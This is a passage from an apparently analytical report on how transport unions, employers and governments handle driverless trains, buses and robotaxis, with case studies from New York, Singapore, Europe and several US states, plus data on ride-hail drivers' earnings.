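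If a conductor costs $100,000 to $150,000 a year in pay and benefits, the $10 million would pay for about 65 to 100 of them. That is a small number for a network of this size, but it is consistent with putting conductors back on the few trains that run without them. The bill would have had a larger effect on the rest of the network, where the MTA could no longer have bargained for one-person crews.

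The veto did not change existing crews. Dieterle argues in *Why Can't New York Get Rid of 2-Person Subway Crews?* that union contracts and support from both parties will keep two-person crews anyway. Local 100's contract was due to expire in 2026, which gave both sides a chance to reopen the issue. By the summer, the union was lobbying for the law again.

The bill's opponents had good data showing how unusual New York is. Researchers at New York University found two operators on only 6 per cent of the more than 400 transit lines they studied around the world, and one or none on the rest, according to the NYU Marron Institute's *Research on Subway Operators Influences New York Governor*. This is convincing evidence that a metro doesn't generally need a second crew member, but it is less useful for deciding what New York would have to install before running trains with one. Many of its trains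 are very long and some platforms curve, so a driver working alone may need cameras or other equipment to see every door.

### Laws that keep a person on the bus

State lawmakers have paid more attention to crews on trucks and trains than on transit buses. California's legislature passed bills in 2023 and 2024 to require a human operator in heavy driverless trucks, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both. In July 2026, the Rhode Island Governor's Office (2026) announced a ceremonial signing of a law requiring two crew members on freight trains. For buses, California's Assembly Bill 96 requires notice and bargaining but does not require agencies to keep staff on board. No state seems to have passed a law specifically to keep an operator on every transit bus.

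The main attempt to require human drivers in 2026 was federal. The BUILD America Act, a five-year transport bill introduced in the House of Representatives on 18 May, would require school buses to have a human driver with a commercial licence. According to the TWU's magazine, legislators refused to extend the rule to transit buses, partly because Jacksonville, Florida, already runs self-driving vehicles on a 3.5-mile loop.

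Under the bill, autonomous transit buses would have to pass a federal testing programme and follow new safety rules. A committee with several union members, including representatives of firefighters and police, would draft the rules. One rule would have to set out the operator's duties besides driving, such as helping disabled passengers board and alerting emergency services. Samuelsen believes this "effectively builds in a human operator requirement".

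That reading may be too hopeful. Unless the rule requires someone aboard to perform these duties, a manufacturer could propose an automatic ramp and a remote supervisor instead. The union is more certain to gain time, since writing the tests and rules could take years. A House committee approved the bill on 22 May, but as of July neither the full House nor the Senate had passed it. If Congress doesn't pass it by early January 2027, the bill will have to be reintroduced.

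### Firemen on locomotives without a fire

On American railways, an agreement kept a post after its main task had gone. The fireman on a steam locomotive tended the fire and the boiler, and a diesel locomotive has neither. When diesels began to appear in the 1930s, the firemen's union feared for its members' jobs, and in 1937 the railways agreed to put a fireman on all but the lightest diesels.

The promise cost the railways little at first because they had few diesels, just as COTA had no driverless buses in 2024. By about 1960 diesels had replaced nearly all steam locomotives, and the railways were paying tens of thousands of firemen. The union argued that a fireman helped the driver watch the track, checked the engines and could stop the train if the driver collapsed. The railways replied that on freight trains a brakeman, another crew member, already rode in the cab and could keep watch.

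In 1959 the railways formally proposed to end the rule. A presidential commission recommended in 1962 that they phase out firemen on freight trains and in rail yards, but the union refused. In August 1963, hours before a national strike was due to begin, Congress ordered the two sides into binding arbitration, which it had never before imposed on a labour dispute in peacetime.

The arbitrators allowed the railways to abolish about 90 per cent of firemen's posts in freight and yard service. The union could choose which posts made up the remaining tenth, so it could keep firemen where it thought the risks were greatest. The outcome for each fireman depended on how long he had served.

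- Those with at least ten years' service could stay until they retired or left.
- Those with two to ten years could stay until the railway offered them a comparable job.
- Those with less than two years could lose their jobs, with severance pay.

The railways had eliminated roughly 18,000 posts by the time the award expired in 1966. The union then tried to win posts back, and the dispute lasted until 1972, when both sides agreed to phase out the remaining posts on freight trains as their holders left. The railways kept some firemen's jobs as training posts for future drivers.

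Some states had "full crew" laws that required a fireman or a minimum number of staff whatever the arbitrators decided. California's voters repealed theirs in 1964, but the Supreme Court upheld Arkansas's laws in 1968, so railways there had to keep crew members whom the award let them remove elsewhere.

The 1937 agreement gave firemen a large benefit: about a quarter of a century of work that the technology no longer required. But the railways kept hiring firemen, so there were recent recruits to dismiss when the rule ended. An attrition agreement in the 1950s could have protected almost everyone already employed, and it would have given the union more control over the terms than it had once Congress stepped in.

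The safety argument was never properly tested. Train accidents increased in the later 1960s, which the unions could blame on smaller crews, but many railways were also neglecting their track. Anyone who removes staff today could test the effect on safety by cutting crews on some lines first and comparing them with similar lines that keep theirs.

### Emergencies, assaults and disabled passengers

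One argument for having staff aboard driverless buses is that drivers do more than drive. TWU officials say that bus operators have performed CPR, reunited lost children with their parents, helped women in labour and reported crimes in progress. These things do happen, but the union gives no figures for how often, or for how often help would have arrived too late without an operator. Transit agencies could find out from their incident logs. Martelaro and colleagues recommend that agencies study the hazards of automation with frontline employees and their unions.

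The best-supported argument for keeping staff on buses is that disabled passengers may need their help. American transit rules require staff to help people with ramps, lifts and wheelchair straps when they need or ask for it. A bus without staff can't meet that duty in the usual way. Automatic ramps and wheelchair spaces that need no straps exist, but they can't guide a blind passenger to a seat or move luggage out of the way. The argument is weaker for trains, because metro stations with level platforms remove much of the need for help with boarding.

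Most evidence on assaults is about how safe people feel. *US bus operators set standard for negotiations involving automation*, from the International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF), cites research in which women perceived automated vehicles as riskier. That matters even if assaults don't increase, since women who feel unsafe may stop travelling at night. The finding doesn't show that a driver behind a screen prevents assaults, or that a steward walking through several vehicles would do worse.

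A person aboard can also make mistakes. Martelaro and colleagues describe an accident in Tokyo in which an automated shuttle hit a blind Paralympic athlete after the operator overrode the system, wrongly assuming that the athlete could see the vehicle. In Columbus in 2020, a passenger fell from her seat when a slow automated shuttle braked sharply, even though an operator was aboard. Staff may be more useful for helping people after such an accident than for preventing it.

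The federation's urban transport director, Alana Dave, also says that the Columbus agreement ensures "a social and democratic say" over technology. The agreement gives employees a say, but passengers and taxpayers don't vote in union elections, and their interests may differ from the drivers'. A public hearing or a vote of the transit authority's board would represent them more directly.

### Cost, frequency and the record of driverless metros

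Critics of these rules focus mostly on what else the money could buy. In a *New York Times* essay, Nicholas Bagley and Robert Gordon cited the Columbus clause and the New York crew bill as cases where unions "resist technology that could save money and improve lives". The Transport Workers Union quotes this in the spring 2026 issue of *TWU Express* and replies that it isn't against technology.

A two-person rule would double the staff needed for the 30-train line in the earlier example from 208 to 416. With one person per train, those 416 people could staff 60 trains, but a real line would also need more trains, power and track space to double its service. Better service also depends on how the operator uses the savings. Critics of New York's rule can show that it makes each extra train more expensive to run, but not that the MTA would spend the savings on running more trains.

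Metros with no staff aboard have had few serious accidents in more than forty years. In Osaka in 1993, a driverless train failed to stop at the end of the line, injuring about 200 people. In Yokohama in 2019, a train set off in the wrong direction and hit the buffers, injuring at least 14. In Kuala Lumpur in 2021, two trains collided on a driverless line, injuring more than 200 people, but a driver was operating one of them.

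This record makes it hard to argue that unattended metros are generally dangerous. It doesn't prove that removing the driver made them safer, because most of these lines also have platform doors, which stop people from falling or jumping onto the track. A line with doors and a driver would get much of the same protection. Nobody seems to have published casualty rates that separate the effect of the doors from the effect of removing the driver.

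The metro record is also a poor guide to buses, which share the road and carry standing passengers who can fall when the bus brakes. Zack Tatz, government affairs director of the Transport Workers Union (TWU), points out in another issue of its *TWU Tech Newsletter* that the United States has no enforceable safety standard for autonomous vehicles. Until there is one, a transit agency has no agreed test to convince its drivers or passengers that a bus is safe without an operator.

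### When a union can trade its veto

A veto helps a union bargain only if the employer wants to automate and the union might say yes. Neither condition clearly holds in Columbus. COTA has shown no wish to remove drivers, and the Transport Workers Union (TWU) wants an operator on every transit vehicle "no matter the level of automation achieved", according to its *Our Campaign Update*. If the union means this literally, COTA can offer nothing in exchange for its consent.

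A deal is possible if the union will accept fewer than one staff member per bus. In the worked example for buses, automation saves 30 per cent of the cost per hour. Putting a steward on a third of the buses, at a driver's pay, would reduce that saving by about 17 percentage points, to 13 per cent. For every 100 drivers, the agency would then employ 20 supervisors and 33 stewards. It could offer those jobs to drivers first and cut the remaining 47 posts through attrition. It could assign the stewards to late-night buses and to routes that many disabled passengers use, where the case for having them is strongest.

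A union can easily win a veto over driverless buses while they are still years away, but the employer then has no reason to offer anything for its consent. The union can get the most in return when the agency has a vehicle that works and wants to order more. If the union still refuses at that point, the employer may try to change the law, as the railways did, or passengers may switch to robotaxi companies that the contract doesn't bind. Contracts like COTA's last only three years, so the union may have to defend the clause several times before it can trade its consent for anything.

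## Automated buses: what is agreed before drivers leave the vehicle

Few bus drivers have a veto like the one in Columbus. Most first encounter automation in a pilot project that has a worker on every vehicle and puts no jobs at risk. Such projects usually follow four steps, each raising different questions about staff.

| Step | Who is aboard | What workers need to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Testing without passengers | Safety operator | Who gets the job, with what training, and who is liable after a crash |
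| Passenger service with a safety operator | Safety operator | Pay grade, breaks, and whether the bus adds to the timetable or replaces a driver's shift |
| Remote supervision with staff still aboard | Steward | The steward's pay, and who employs the remote supervisors |
| Remote supervision with nobody aboard | Nobody | Buses per supervisor, redeployment and pay protection |

Engineers work in this order because they need evidence from each step before they can safely take the next. This order suits drivers less well, since the hardest questions about jobs and pay come last, often years after the transport authority has chosen the vehicles. But bus drivers keep their bargaining power longer than metro drivers do, because operators convert bus networks route by route. A strike would still stop most services long after the first driverless bus has started running.

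Few projects have completed all four steps, and the best-known examples run mostly away from ordinary traffic. Rotterdam's shuttles have their own lane for most of the route. In Eiheiji, Japan, small electric carts began running without a driver in 2023 along two kilometres of disused railway, with one remote supervisor for up to three carts.

### Why a pilot creates jobs

If six automated buses run 19 hours a day and each worker spends 1,000 hours a year aboard, as in the earlier staffing example, the pilot needs about 42 safety operators. No driver loses a shift if the buses run in addition to the normal timetable, and the company can truthfully announce 42 new jobs. But once each supervisor looks after five buses, the same service needs about eight people.

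Employment during a pilot is a very poor guide to employment afterwards. The better safety operators do their work, the sooner the company can do without them. A driver who volunteers for the job would be wise to ask for a written right to return to ordinary driving, with the same seniority, when the pilot ends.

### Singapore's bus pilot

Singapore has the fullest public record of government, employers and unions planning this change together. The Land Transport Authority (LTA) plans the bus network, and four companies run the services and employ the drivers, known as bus captains. In October 2025 LTA ordered six automated buses with 16 seats each, for a three-year pilot on two short routes run by SBS Transit. According to LTA (2025), the order cost S$8.14 million, or nearly S$1.4 million per bus. This price includes the control system, chargers and maintenance, so it is a poor guide to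 the cost of a large fleet.

The automated buses were to share the routes with ordinary ones. Bus captains would ride aboard as safety operators for at least the first six months, according to Stomp's *Autonomous buses to be tested from mid-2026 around Marina Bay*. If the buses ran smoothly and safely, a remote supervisor would then monitor them continuously, and a customer service officer would replace the safety operator.

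So the published plan stopped at the third step. Every bus would still have carried an officer, and the control centre would have needed more staff. In the worked example for buses, this arrangement costs 20 per cent more than an ordinary bus if the officer earns a driver's wage, and breaks even if the officer earns 60 per cent of it. On these figures, an operator that wanted to save money while keeping staff aboard would have to pay them even less than that, so the officer's pay grade would have been the most important point for the union to settle.

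None of this happened. In July, Sun (2026) still promised the pilot in *Speech by Senior Minister of State for Transport and National Development*, but warned that the technology was less mature for buses than for cars. The automated buses carried fewer people than ordinary ones, and operators had yet to work out how to serve elderly passengers, disabled passengers and parents with pushchairs. By October, only one of the six buses had passed LTA's first safety test, according to *LTA autonomous bus pilot* on the enthusiasts' site Land Transport Guru.

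LTA dropped both routes on 12 October. AsiaOne's *LTA drops plan to trial driverless buses on 2 SBS Transit routes* (2026) reports that it is now looking at "narrower use cases" such as employee shuttles before it returns to public services. According to Land Transport Guru, the transport minister told parliament in November that all six buses would go to such uses.

The cancellation gives bus captains more time, but the union loses a chance to test its ideas. An employee shuttle carries a small, regular group of passengers, so it may not need a customer service officer. If a private company runs it, the staff may not be covered by the public bus operators' agreements. The union therefore has reason to keep track of where the six buses are used next.

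### What the bus captains have been offered

The first agreement was on training. In October 2019, the National Transport Workers' Union signed a memorandum with LTA, all four bus operators and three other bodies on preparing bus captains for automated buses (LTA, *Equipping Public Bus Captains for Future Roles*, 2019). This was six years before LTA ordered the six buses, a much longer lead time than RATP allowed for its talks over line 1. The 2025 plan again included commitments to train bus captains as safety operators and to prepare courses for other new jobs, such as fleet manager.

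The union belongs to the National Trades Union Congress (NTUC), a federation with close ties to the governing party. Several NTUC leaders sit in parliament, including Yeo Wan Ling, who is also the transport union's executive secretary. Strikes are very rare in Singapore, and the bus drivers' strike at the operator SMRT in 2012 was illegal. The union's influence comes mainly from its access to ministers and its seats on committees. These can get drivers' concerns into a policy early, but the union has little leverage if the government refuses.

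The union surveyed close to 500 bus captains and technicians in 2025. According to NTUC (2026), one in three worried that automation would affect their jobs; their main fear was job security, followed by lower pay. Another third expected drivers to keep an important role and thought widespread adoption was still far off. It is unclear how the union chose the respondents, so the shares may not hold for the whole workforce.

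In February 2026 the union brought 40 of these workers together with the heads of all four operators, in the first of a year-long series of meetings. The workers asked how retraining would work, whether older workers would have equal access to the new jobs, and what would happen to their income. Jane Lili Lee, a bus captain at Tower Transit, said the matter "concerns our rice bowl" and hoped the government would ensure job security.

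The operators expressed goodwill and promised training. Go-Ahead's managing director said that no worker "willing to learn and adapt" should be left behind, which makes the promise conditional. SMRT and SBS Transit promised new skills and new roles. None of the four statements mentions a job guarantee or protected pay, the two things workers in the survey worried about most.

In NTUC's interview *Yeo Wan Ling*, Yeo says that bus captains put only 20 per cent of their effort into driving and 80 per cent into dealing with customers. She proposes that captains could stop driving and become "care captains", who would look after passengers much as conductors once did. This would need little retraining. Her figures come from what drivers told her rather than from a time study, and 80 per cent seems high for people who drive a large vehicle through traffic all day.

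The argument could also help employers. If driving is only a fifth of the job, the care captain should keep most of the driver's wage. But an employer can reply that it pays extra for the driving licence and the responsibility for a moving bus. A union that adopts the idea should settle the wage before it gives up the driving.

Yeo also asks who pays if a safety operator is injured, and what liability the operator bears after an accident. These questions are urgent because they arise on the first day of testing. Companies must file plans that specify when a safety operator must take over or brake, according to the Ministry of Transport's *Strengthening Safety and Handover Protocols for Deployment of Self-Driving Shuttle Buses* (2026). Such a plan could be used as evidence against a worker who reacted too late, so unions have good reason to read it before their members start work on the buses.

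### Money for taxi and private-hire drivers

In Singapore, taxi and private-hire drivers face automation sooner than bus captains. Since April 2026, automated shuttles have carried passengers on fixed routes in Punggol, a residential district. The ride-hailing company Grab and the taxi company ComfortDelGro had 16 shuttles in July, each with a safety operator. Waymo plans to start fully driverless rides in Singapore in 2028.

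Automated vehicles in Singapore so far compete very little with taxi drivers. They completed 35,600 rides in the first nine months of 2026 (Wong, 2026, *Singapore autonomous vehicles complete 35,600 rides accident-free in 9M 2026*), or about 130 a day. Even if every ride had replaced a taxi trip, and a taxi driver makes 15 trips a day, they would have replaced the work of nine drivers out of more than 70,000.

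CNA's *Seven autonomous vehicle incidents flagged in LTA’s first report* (2026) reports that nobody was hurt in any traffic incident involving an automated vehicle, so the safety record so far gives the government no reason to stop. But safety operators were aboard during that period, so the record doesn't show whether the vehicles are ready to run without them.

The government worked with NTUC, Grab and ComfortDelGro on a support package for these drivers, which it announced on 7 July 2026. The Ministry of Transport's *More Options for Taxi and Private Hire Car Drivers* (2026) describes the package's three parts.

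- **Hiring support.** An employer that takes on a driver and retrains them can receive up to 90 per cent of their salary during the training. One programme prepares drivers to be safety operators, remote supervisors or fleet managers. Another leads to work as a bus captain.
- **Training money.** From January 2027, for three years, drivers can claim S$20 an hour while they attend short courses, up to 80 hours in all.
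- **Advice.** The government and NTUC will run career fairs and a website.

The hiring support is the strongest part of the package, because drivers have a job offer before they begin the programme. The support pays for a period of training, but the package does not specify how many vacancies there will be or what the jobs will pay afterwards.

Each driver can receive at most S$1,600 in training money, for the equivalent of two working weeks. If 70,000 drivers all claimed the maximum, the total would be S$112 million. Yeo welcomed the money because drivers lose income and still pay rent on their cars while they study. Salaried bus captains don't have this problem. The money is enough to try out a new skill but would not support a driver through a long course.

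Only a small share of drivers can move into new jobs with automated vehicles. In September 2025, Grab was training a little over ten of its former drivers as safety operators, according to The Straits Times' *Wanted* (2025). One was 55 and had driven for nine years, which shows that an older driver can make the change. But these jobs disappear when vehicles no longer carry a safety operator.

Bus driving offers far more places. Taxi drivers can become bus drivers after two to six months of training, which they can do part-time, according to CNA's *Taxi, private-hire drivers can switch to bus driving under new career pathway* (2026). The government has raised bus captains' salaries and signing bonuses to attract recruits.

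Moving to a bus company makes sense for a 55-year-old driver whose job is threatened by robotaxis. Automation threatens bus driving too, but full-size driverless buses are further off than robotaxis, and bus companies need staff now. A 30-year-old who makes the same move may have to retrain again in mid-career, and would have a good case for asking the bus company for a guarantee when joining.

Others want faster automation because of the same shortage. In *Speech by Louis Chua on accelerating autonomous vehicle rollout*, the opposition MP asks the government for numerical targets and wants it to speed up bus automation above all. The shortage is a sound reason to automate buses before taxis, whose drivers are plentiful and depend on every fare, but taxis are being automated first.

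### The October 2026 call to track earnings

On 7 October 2026 parliament debated a bill to let trials on public roads continue until the end of 2028. Yeo and Melvin Yong, another NTUC leader and MP, supported it but asked for safeguards. Yeo expected drivers to lose income gradually, through fewer bookings, longer waits and lower earnings, rather than in a wave of dismissals. According to NTUC's *Autonomous vehicles in Singapore* (2026), she made three requests:

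1. a roadmap with the stages of the rollout and the conditions for moving from one to the next;
2. records of drivers' trips, waiting times and earnings, starting before the number of automated vehicles grows much, with any measurable harm taken into account when the government sets the pace;
3. continued consultation with the associations that represent taxi and private-hire drivers.

Yong asked how the government would measure whether it was meeting its assurance that automation would not outpace support for drivers. He suggested counting how many workers had trained and how many had moved into new jobs, and checking whether there were enough suitable jobs.

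The timing in Yeo's second request matters because nobody can reconstruct a baseline once robotaxis have changed the market. Trip numbers alone would understate the harm. Suppose a driver makes 20 trips a day at S$15 each and pays S$100 in rent and other fixed costs, which leaves S$200. If robotaxis take a tenth of the trips, takings fall 10 per cent to S$270, but income after costs falls 15 per cent to S$170.

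Average earnings can mislead because they may rise when the lowest-earning drivers quit, even as the occupation shrinks. The authorities would need to follow the same drivers over time and count those who leave. Taxi and ride-hailing companies already hold most of these data, so the cost should be modest.

Baey Yam Keng, minister of state for transport, replied that taxi and private-hire drivers were the government's priority and that he expected no immediate impact on their livelihoods. At 130 rides a day, he is very likely right about the immediate impact. Neither statement commits the government to tracking drivers' earnings or to slowing automation if they fall. Sun's promise in July to automate "at a pace acceptable to residents, commuters and drivers" has the same weakness, because it doesn't specify who decides what drivers find acceptable.

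The next opportunity is the full law on automated vehicles that the government aims to introduce in 2027, according to Berita Harian's *Kenderaan Berautonomi* (2026), a year before Waymo's planned launch. A duty to publish drivers' earnings, or a condition in each company's licence, would bind later ministers, unlike a speech. NTUC is also working with the Lee Kuan Yew Centre for Innovative Cities on *Just transitions on the road*, a study of how bus, taxi and private-hire drivers could make the change. The study began in November 2025 and could supply evidence for the law if it finishes in time.

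### Hamburg and Oslo: which agreement covers the supervisor

Singapore's plans concentrate on training people to supervise vehicles remotely. In Europe, where collective agreements often cover a single company or industry, a supervisor's terms may depend even more on the employer.

Two companies in Hamburg's automated vehicle project, ALIKE, could employ the people who supervise its driverless vehicles. Hochbahn, the city-owned bus and metro operator, has a works council and a collective agreement with ver.di, the main union in German local transport. MOIA, which is owned by Volkswagen, runs shared rides in minibuses. If Hochbahn supervises the vehicles from its own control centre, ver.di mainly has to negotiate the supervisors' pay grade under the existing agreement. If another company supervises the vehicles under contract, Hochbahn's agreement does not automatically apply, and the union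 has to win terms there separately.

German drivers also face a legal barrier that employers can't waive. Detailed rules issued in 2022 required anyone carrying out technical supervision to have an engineering degree or a technician's qualification in a related field, and few bus drivers have either. Under such rules, a union would do better to ask for paid time to earn the qualification, or for other control-centre and field jobs that don't require it, than for a general right to apply.

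Oslo's transport authority, Ruter, buys its bus services from contractors. Its first automated shuttles came in 2019 from Holo, a Danish specialist that employed the safety operators itself. In Stavanger, an established bus company, Vy, operated a full-size automated bus. A company like Vy would normally apply Norway's national collective agreement for the bus industry, but a technology firm may not be a party to it. A transport authority could remove this difference by requiring the same pay and conditions from whoever wins the contract.

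Ver.di and Norwegian transport unions belong to the European Transport Workers' Federation (ETF), whose members commit to putting automation clauses in their collective agreements. This is a shared demand rather than a negotiated result. It doesn't specify how many buses each supervisor would oversee or what the job would pay, so negotiators in each city have to work out those terms themselves.

### Dublin drivers meet before there is a plan

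On 7 September 2026, about two dozen bus, train and tram drivers met at Liberty Hall, the headquarters of the Irish union SIPTU, for a seminar on automation. Tranum (2026) reports in *Public transport drivers tease out how to respond* that the transport department says there are "no current plans or active discussions" about automating Dublin's trams, suburban trains, heavy rail or buses.

MetroLink, the underground line planned between Dublin city and Swords, is designed to run without drivers. It will not directly displace any workers, but SIPTU still has an interest in representing the line's control-centre and station staff, as the union at Vancouver's SkyTrain does.

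The advantage of meeting this early is that employers lose nothing today by promising to give notice, offer drivers new jobs first, or locate control rooms in Ireland. COTA accepted the Columbus clause in similar circumstances. The disadvantage is that SIPTU can't yet bargain over job numbers, because nobody knows how many posts a project would remove or when.

The three groups of drivers may also want different things. Train and tram drivers could reasonably accept a slow conversion with guaranteed transfers, as in Paris. Bus drivers work for different companies, whose contracts with the transport authority expire, so they have more to gain from terms the authority writes into every contract. The union would find it easier to campaign for a single demand, but that could leave one group with protection designed for another.

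### How much has been signed

Singapore's unions, employers and government have produced many statements, but only some of them bind anybody.

| Measure in Singapore | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Training bus captains for automated buses | Memorandum signed in 2019 |
| Training contractors and about 20,000 workers across public transport | Memorandum between NTUC, the transport union and SMRT, signed in October 2025 |
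| Protected meal breaks, and a two-hour limit on new bus routes | Accepted by all four operators, which are introducing them in phases |
| Salary support and training money for taxi and private-hire drivers | Government programme |
| A pace that drivers find acceptable | Ministers' promise |
| Tracking of trips and earnings | Request by NTUC's MPs |

The meal breaks are the best evidence that Singapore's method can produce binding rules as well as goodwill, although they are unrelated to automation. A joint task force of government, employers and unions set precise limits, which operators must build into their rosters as new contracts begin. A similar task force could set a maximum number of buses per supervisor or a wage for care captains.

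The signed documents on automation deal with training. Consultation has covered jobs and pay at length but has not produced a published guarantee on either. The government and the operators are under less pressure to offer one now that the two public routes have been cancelled, although it would also cost them very little while no bus captain's job is at risk.

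## Taxi and ride-hail drivers without an employer

The agreements in Paris, Madrid and Copenhagen all relied on an employer that could offer drivers other work or training. Most taxi and ride-hail drivers are self-employed, and companies such as Uber and Lyft connect them with passengers through an app and take a fee. Waymo never employed these drivers either, so it has none to redeploy and owes nothing to those who lose passengers to its cars.

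British drivers have a little more protection. The Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that Uber's drivers are "workers", a category between employee and self-employed, with a right to the minimum wage and holiday pay. But they can't claim redundancy pay, and Uber applies the minimum wage only from the moment a driver accepts a trip. If robotaxis leave drivers waiting longer between passengers, the minimum wage doesn't cover the extra waiting.

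### Losing trips instead of a job

These drivers have no employer to dismiss them, but they get fewer trips. As in the earlier Singapore example, their income falls faster than their takings because they have fixed costs.

A loan can also trap a driver in the job. Suppose a driver owes $20,000 on a car, and its price drops to $14,000 because many drivers are selling. To quit and sell the car, the driver needs $6,000 in cash to pay off the rest of the loan. A driver who can't find the money has to keep working, which leaves more drivers competing for the remaining passengers.

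Licences that drivers can buy and sell carry a bigger risk. In 2014, a medallion, the licence to run a yellow cab in New York, cost more than $1 million, and thousands of drivers had borrowed to buy one. Within about five years, prices fell below $200,000. Reckless lending had inflated prices, and Uber and Lyft had added tens of thousands of competing cars. In 2021 the city, the largest lender and the New York Taxi Workers Alliance agreed to cut many of these debts to $170,000 each, with the city guaranteeing repayment. If robotaxis now take these drivers' passengers, taxpayers may have to cover some of the repayments.

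### What the earnings data show

Nobody seems to have published a study that isolates the effect of robotaxis on drivers' earnings. The best data come from Gridwise, which makes an app that drivers use to track their work. Gridwise Analytics (2026) compared Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco with the United States as a whole. The table adds hourly pay from The Rideshare Guy's *New Data Shows AVs Are Cutting Into Rideshare Driver Pay* and platform fees from a later Gridwise report.

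| Measure | Period | Change in robotaxi cities | National comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay | July 2024 to July 2025 | San Francisco −6.9%, Austin −5.3%, Los Angeles −4.7%, Phoenix −3.8% | +1.0% |
| Trips per hour | 2024 to 2025 | −5.3% | −2.6% |
| Share of the fare kept by platforms | Spring 2024 to spring 2026 | −17.6% | +6.9% |

The gap in trips per hour is small so far. Over the same hours, a driver who used to complete 100 trips a week would have lost more trips than the average American driver, but the difference would be fewer than three. Trips per hour fell further in Los Angeles, by nearly 10 per cent.

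The later report, Gridwise's *Robotaxis are active in more cities than ever*, makes the effect on drivers' earnings less clear. In San Francisco, where Waymo had grown fastest, drivers earned 16 per cent more per quarter in spring 2026 than two years before. The median passenger still paid $16.95, but the platforms' median fee fell from $3.10 to $1.64. If drivers received the rest, ignoring taxes and other charges, their share of a typical fare rose from $13.85 to $15.31, or about 11 per cent. Uber and Lyft may have given up some of their own income to keep drivers working.

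In Los Angeles, the platforms' share fell by only 3.3 per cent. Tidmarsh (2026), who also uses Gridwise data, reports in *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* that drivers there have been working less and earning less overall since Waymo arrived. Two cities can't establish a pattern, but they suggest that drivers' losses depend partly on how the platforms respond.

All these figures have serious limits, and Gridwise warns that it can't separate the effect of robotaxis from other changes in the market. Drivers who install its app may differ from those who don't. Quarterly earnings rise when people work longer hours, and the figures don't subtract fuel and repair costs or adjust for inflation. The national average is also a poor comparison for big cities. The Rideshare Guy's *Weekly Roundup* reports that gig workers' earnings fell in 12 of 15 major American metropolitan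 areas in 2025, so at least seven of the falls were outside Gridwise's five robotaxi cities.

As in Singapore, average earnings also leave out the drivers who quit. A Seattle rule doubled base pay per task for delivery drivers in 2024, but An, Garin and Kovak found no lasting gain in monthly earnings. They argue that because anyone can start delivering, more drivers competed for the tasks and each spent more time waiting unpaid. When robotaxis arrive, the same process could run in reverse, with drivers leaving until the rest earned about as much as before.

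That may help explain why trips per hour have fallen so little in San Francisco. Unofficial estimates cited in the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Call for evidence* (2026) gave Waymo about a quarter of the city's ride-hail trips in 2025. If the market had stayed the same size, human drivers would have lost a quarter of their trips. They would have lost none if it had grown by a third. *The economics of self-driving taxis* (2025) reports that overall demand for taxis in San Francisco did rise, so the loss was probably somewhere between none and a quarter.

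Uber's arrival is a better-studied precedent. In *Driving the Gig Economy*, Abraham, Haltiwanger and colleagues found that low-earning taxi drivers became more likely to quit once ride-hailing reached their city, while high earners mostly stayed. Both groups lost earnings in cities with no limit on the number of taxis, but the losses were smaller or absent in more heavily regulated markets. People who had lost other kinds of jobs also found ride-hailing a much better fallback than driving a taxi, and robotaxis threaten that fallback.

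There is much less evidence from Wuhan, where Baidu runs one of China's largest robotaxi services. In 2024 a local taxi company complained to the authorities that four of its 159 taxis had stopped working since April because of falling income. That is 2.5 per cent of one company's fleet, with no comparison group, so it can't show how much of the fall in income robotaxis caused.

### Massachusetts: a union without a contract with Waymo

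American labour law gives bargaining rights to employees, so some states have written separate rules for self-employed drivers. Bloomberg Government's *Uber, Lyft Drop Opposition to California Driver Union Bill* describes one such law in California, and Massachusetts voters approved a similar one in 2024. The Massachusetts law lets a union represent every ride-hail driver once a quarter of active drivers have signed up. The App Drivers Union reached that threshold in 2026 and now represents more than 70,000 drivers, many of whom may not be members.

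The union was negotiating its first contract in November, when thousands of drivers rallied for better pay, according to CBS News' *Massachusetts Uber and Lyft drivers demand better pay, protections* (2026). A contract with Uber and Lyft could settle how their apps divide trips between drivers and robotaxis. But it couldn't bind Waymo, which takes bookings through its own app, so drivers would have to go through the legislature to influence that company.

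Massachusetts unions had been lobbying since at least June 2025 for a bill requiring a human operator in every autonomous vehicle. They opposed a rival bill that the Teamsters (2025), who represent truck and delivery drivers, described as sponsored by Waymo. A union leader told the Boston Globe (*Driverless car policy facing union, industry traffic jam*, 2025) that about 70,000 app drivers and tens of thousands of Teamsters would lose their work. This figure counts everyone in the occupation, so it is an upper limit on job losses rather than a forecast.

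That October, Boston councillors proposed a local rule on driverless services. It would ban them until the city had studied their effect on ride-hail drivers' employment, and would still require a person aboard afterwards, according to Bloomberg Government's *Boston Weighs Curbs on Driverless Taxis in Threat to Waymo* (2025). Even a favourable study would therefore not allow a service without staff.

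In spring 2026, Governor Maura Healey's economic development secretary, Eric Paley, asked labour leaders about a provision that would let companies such as Waymo operate without drivers. They rejected it in April and May, arguing that it could eliminate union jobs and spread to trucking and public transport, according to *Maura Healey drops driverless-car plan after labor pushback* (Bennett, 2026). The bill that followed, the Mass Wins Act, left the provision out, and neither chamber added it. The public learned of this only on 30 November, from the Boston Globe.

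Wilkins (2026), in *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars*, gives most of the credit to the App Drivers Union. That may overstate the union's role, because other unions took part in the talks and Healey was seeking re-election. Public opinion probably helped too. MASSterList, a newsletter on state politics, reported a poll in which three-quarters of voters opposed driverless vehicles, although a coalition of unions had paid for the poll.

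The unions stopped the provision but won nothing that would help drivers if a later one passes. They have no compensation fund, no limit on fleets and no promise about the next bill. Healey's office says it wants to continue the conversation, and the unions could ask for such terms then.

### New York and Washington

In 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul also withdrew a proposal to allow driverless services in New York State outside New York City because it lacked support, according to Gadget Review's *Robotaxis vs. Unions*. Drivers in the city had fought the plan even though it excluded the city, probably because they expected driverless services to come there next. In Illinois, a bill for a pilot programme has stalled while ride-hail drivers warn of job losses, according to *Waymo cars map Chicago while AV bill stalls* (Shepherd, 2026).

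The clearest exchange so far is in a Washington, D.C., bill that would let robotaxis operate while giving ride-hail drivers and the contractors who maintain the vehicles the right to bargain collectively. *DC Bill Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers' Right to Organize* (Rogers, 2026) reports that the 9 November version also limits each operator to 200 vehicles and lets the city set the number of vehicles per remote supervisor. The council has not yet passed the bill. Bargaining rights would help drivers win better terms from Uber but wouldn't replace trips lost to another company.

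### London: consent without control

The UK government issues permits for driverless passenger services, but it can't issue one for London unless Transport for London (TfL) consents. This gives TfL, a public authority, a veto somewhat like the union's in Columbus. TfL has no say over testing and can't issue or withdraw permits itself.

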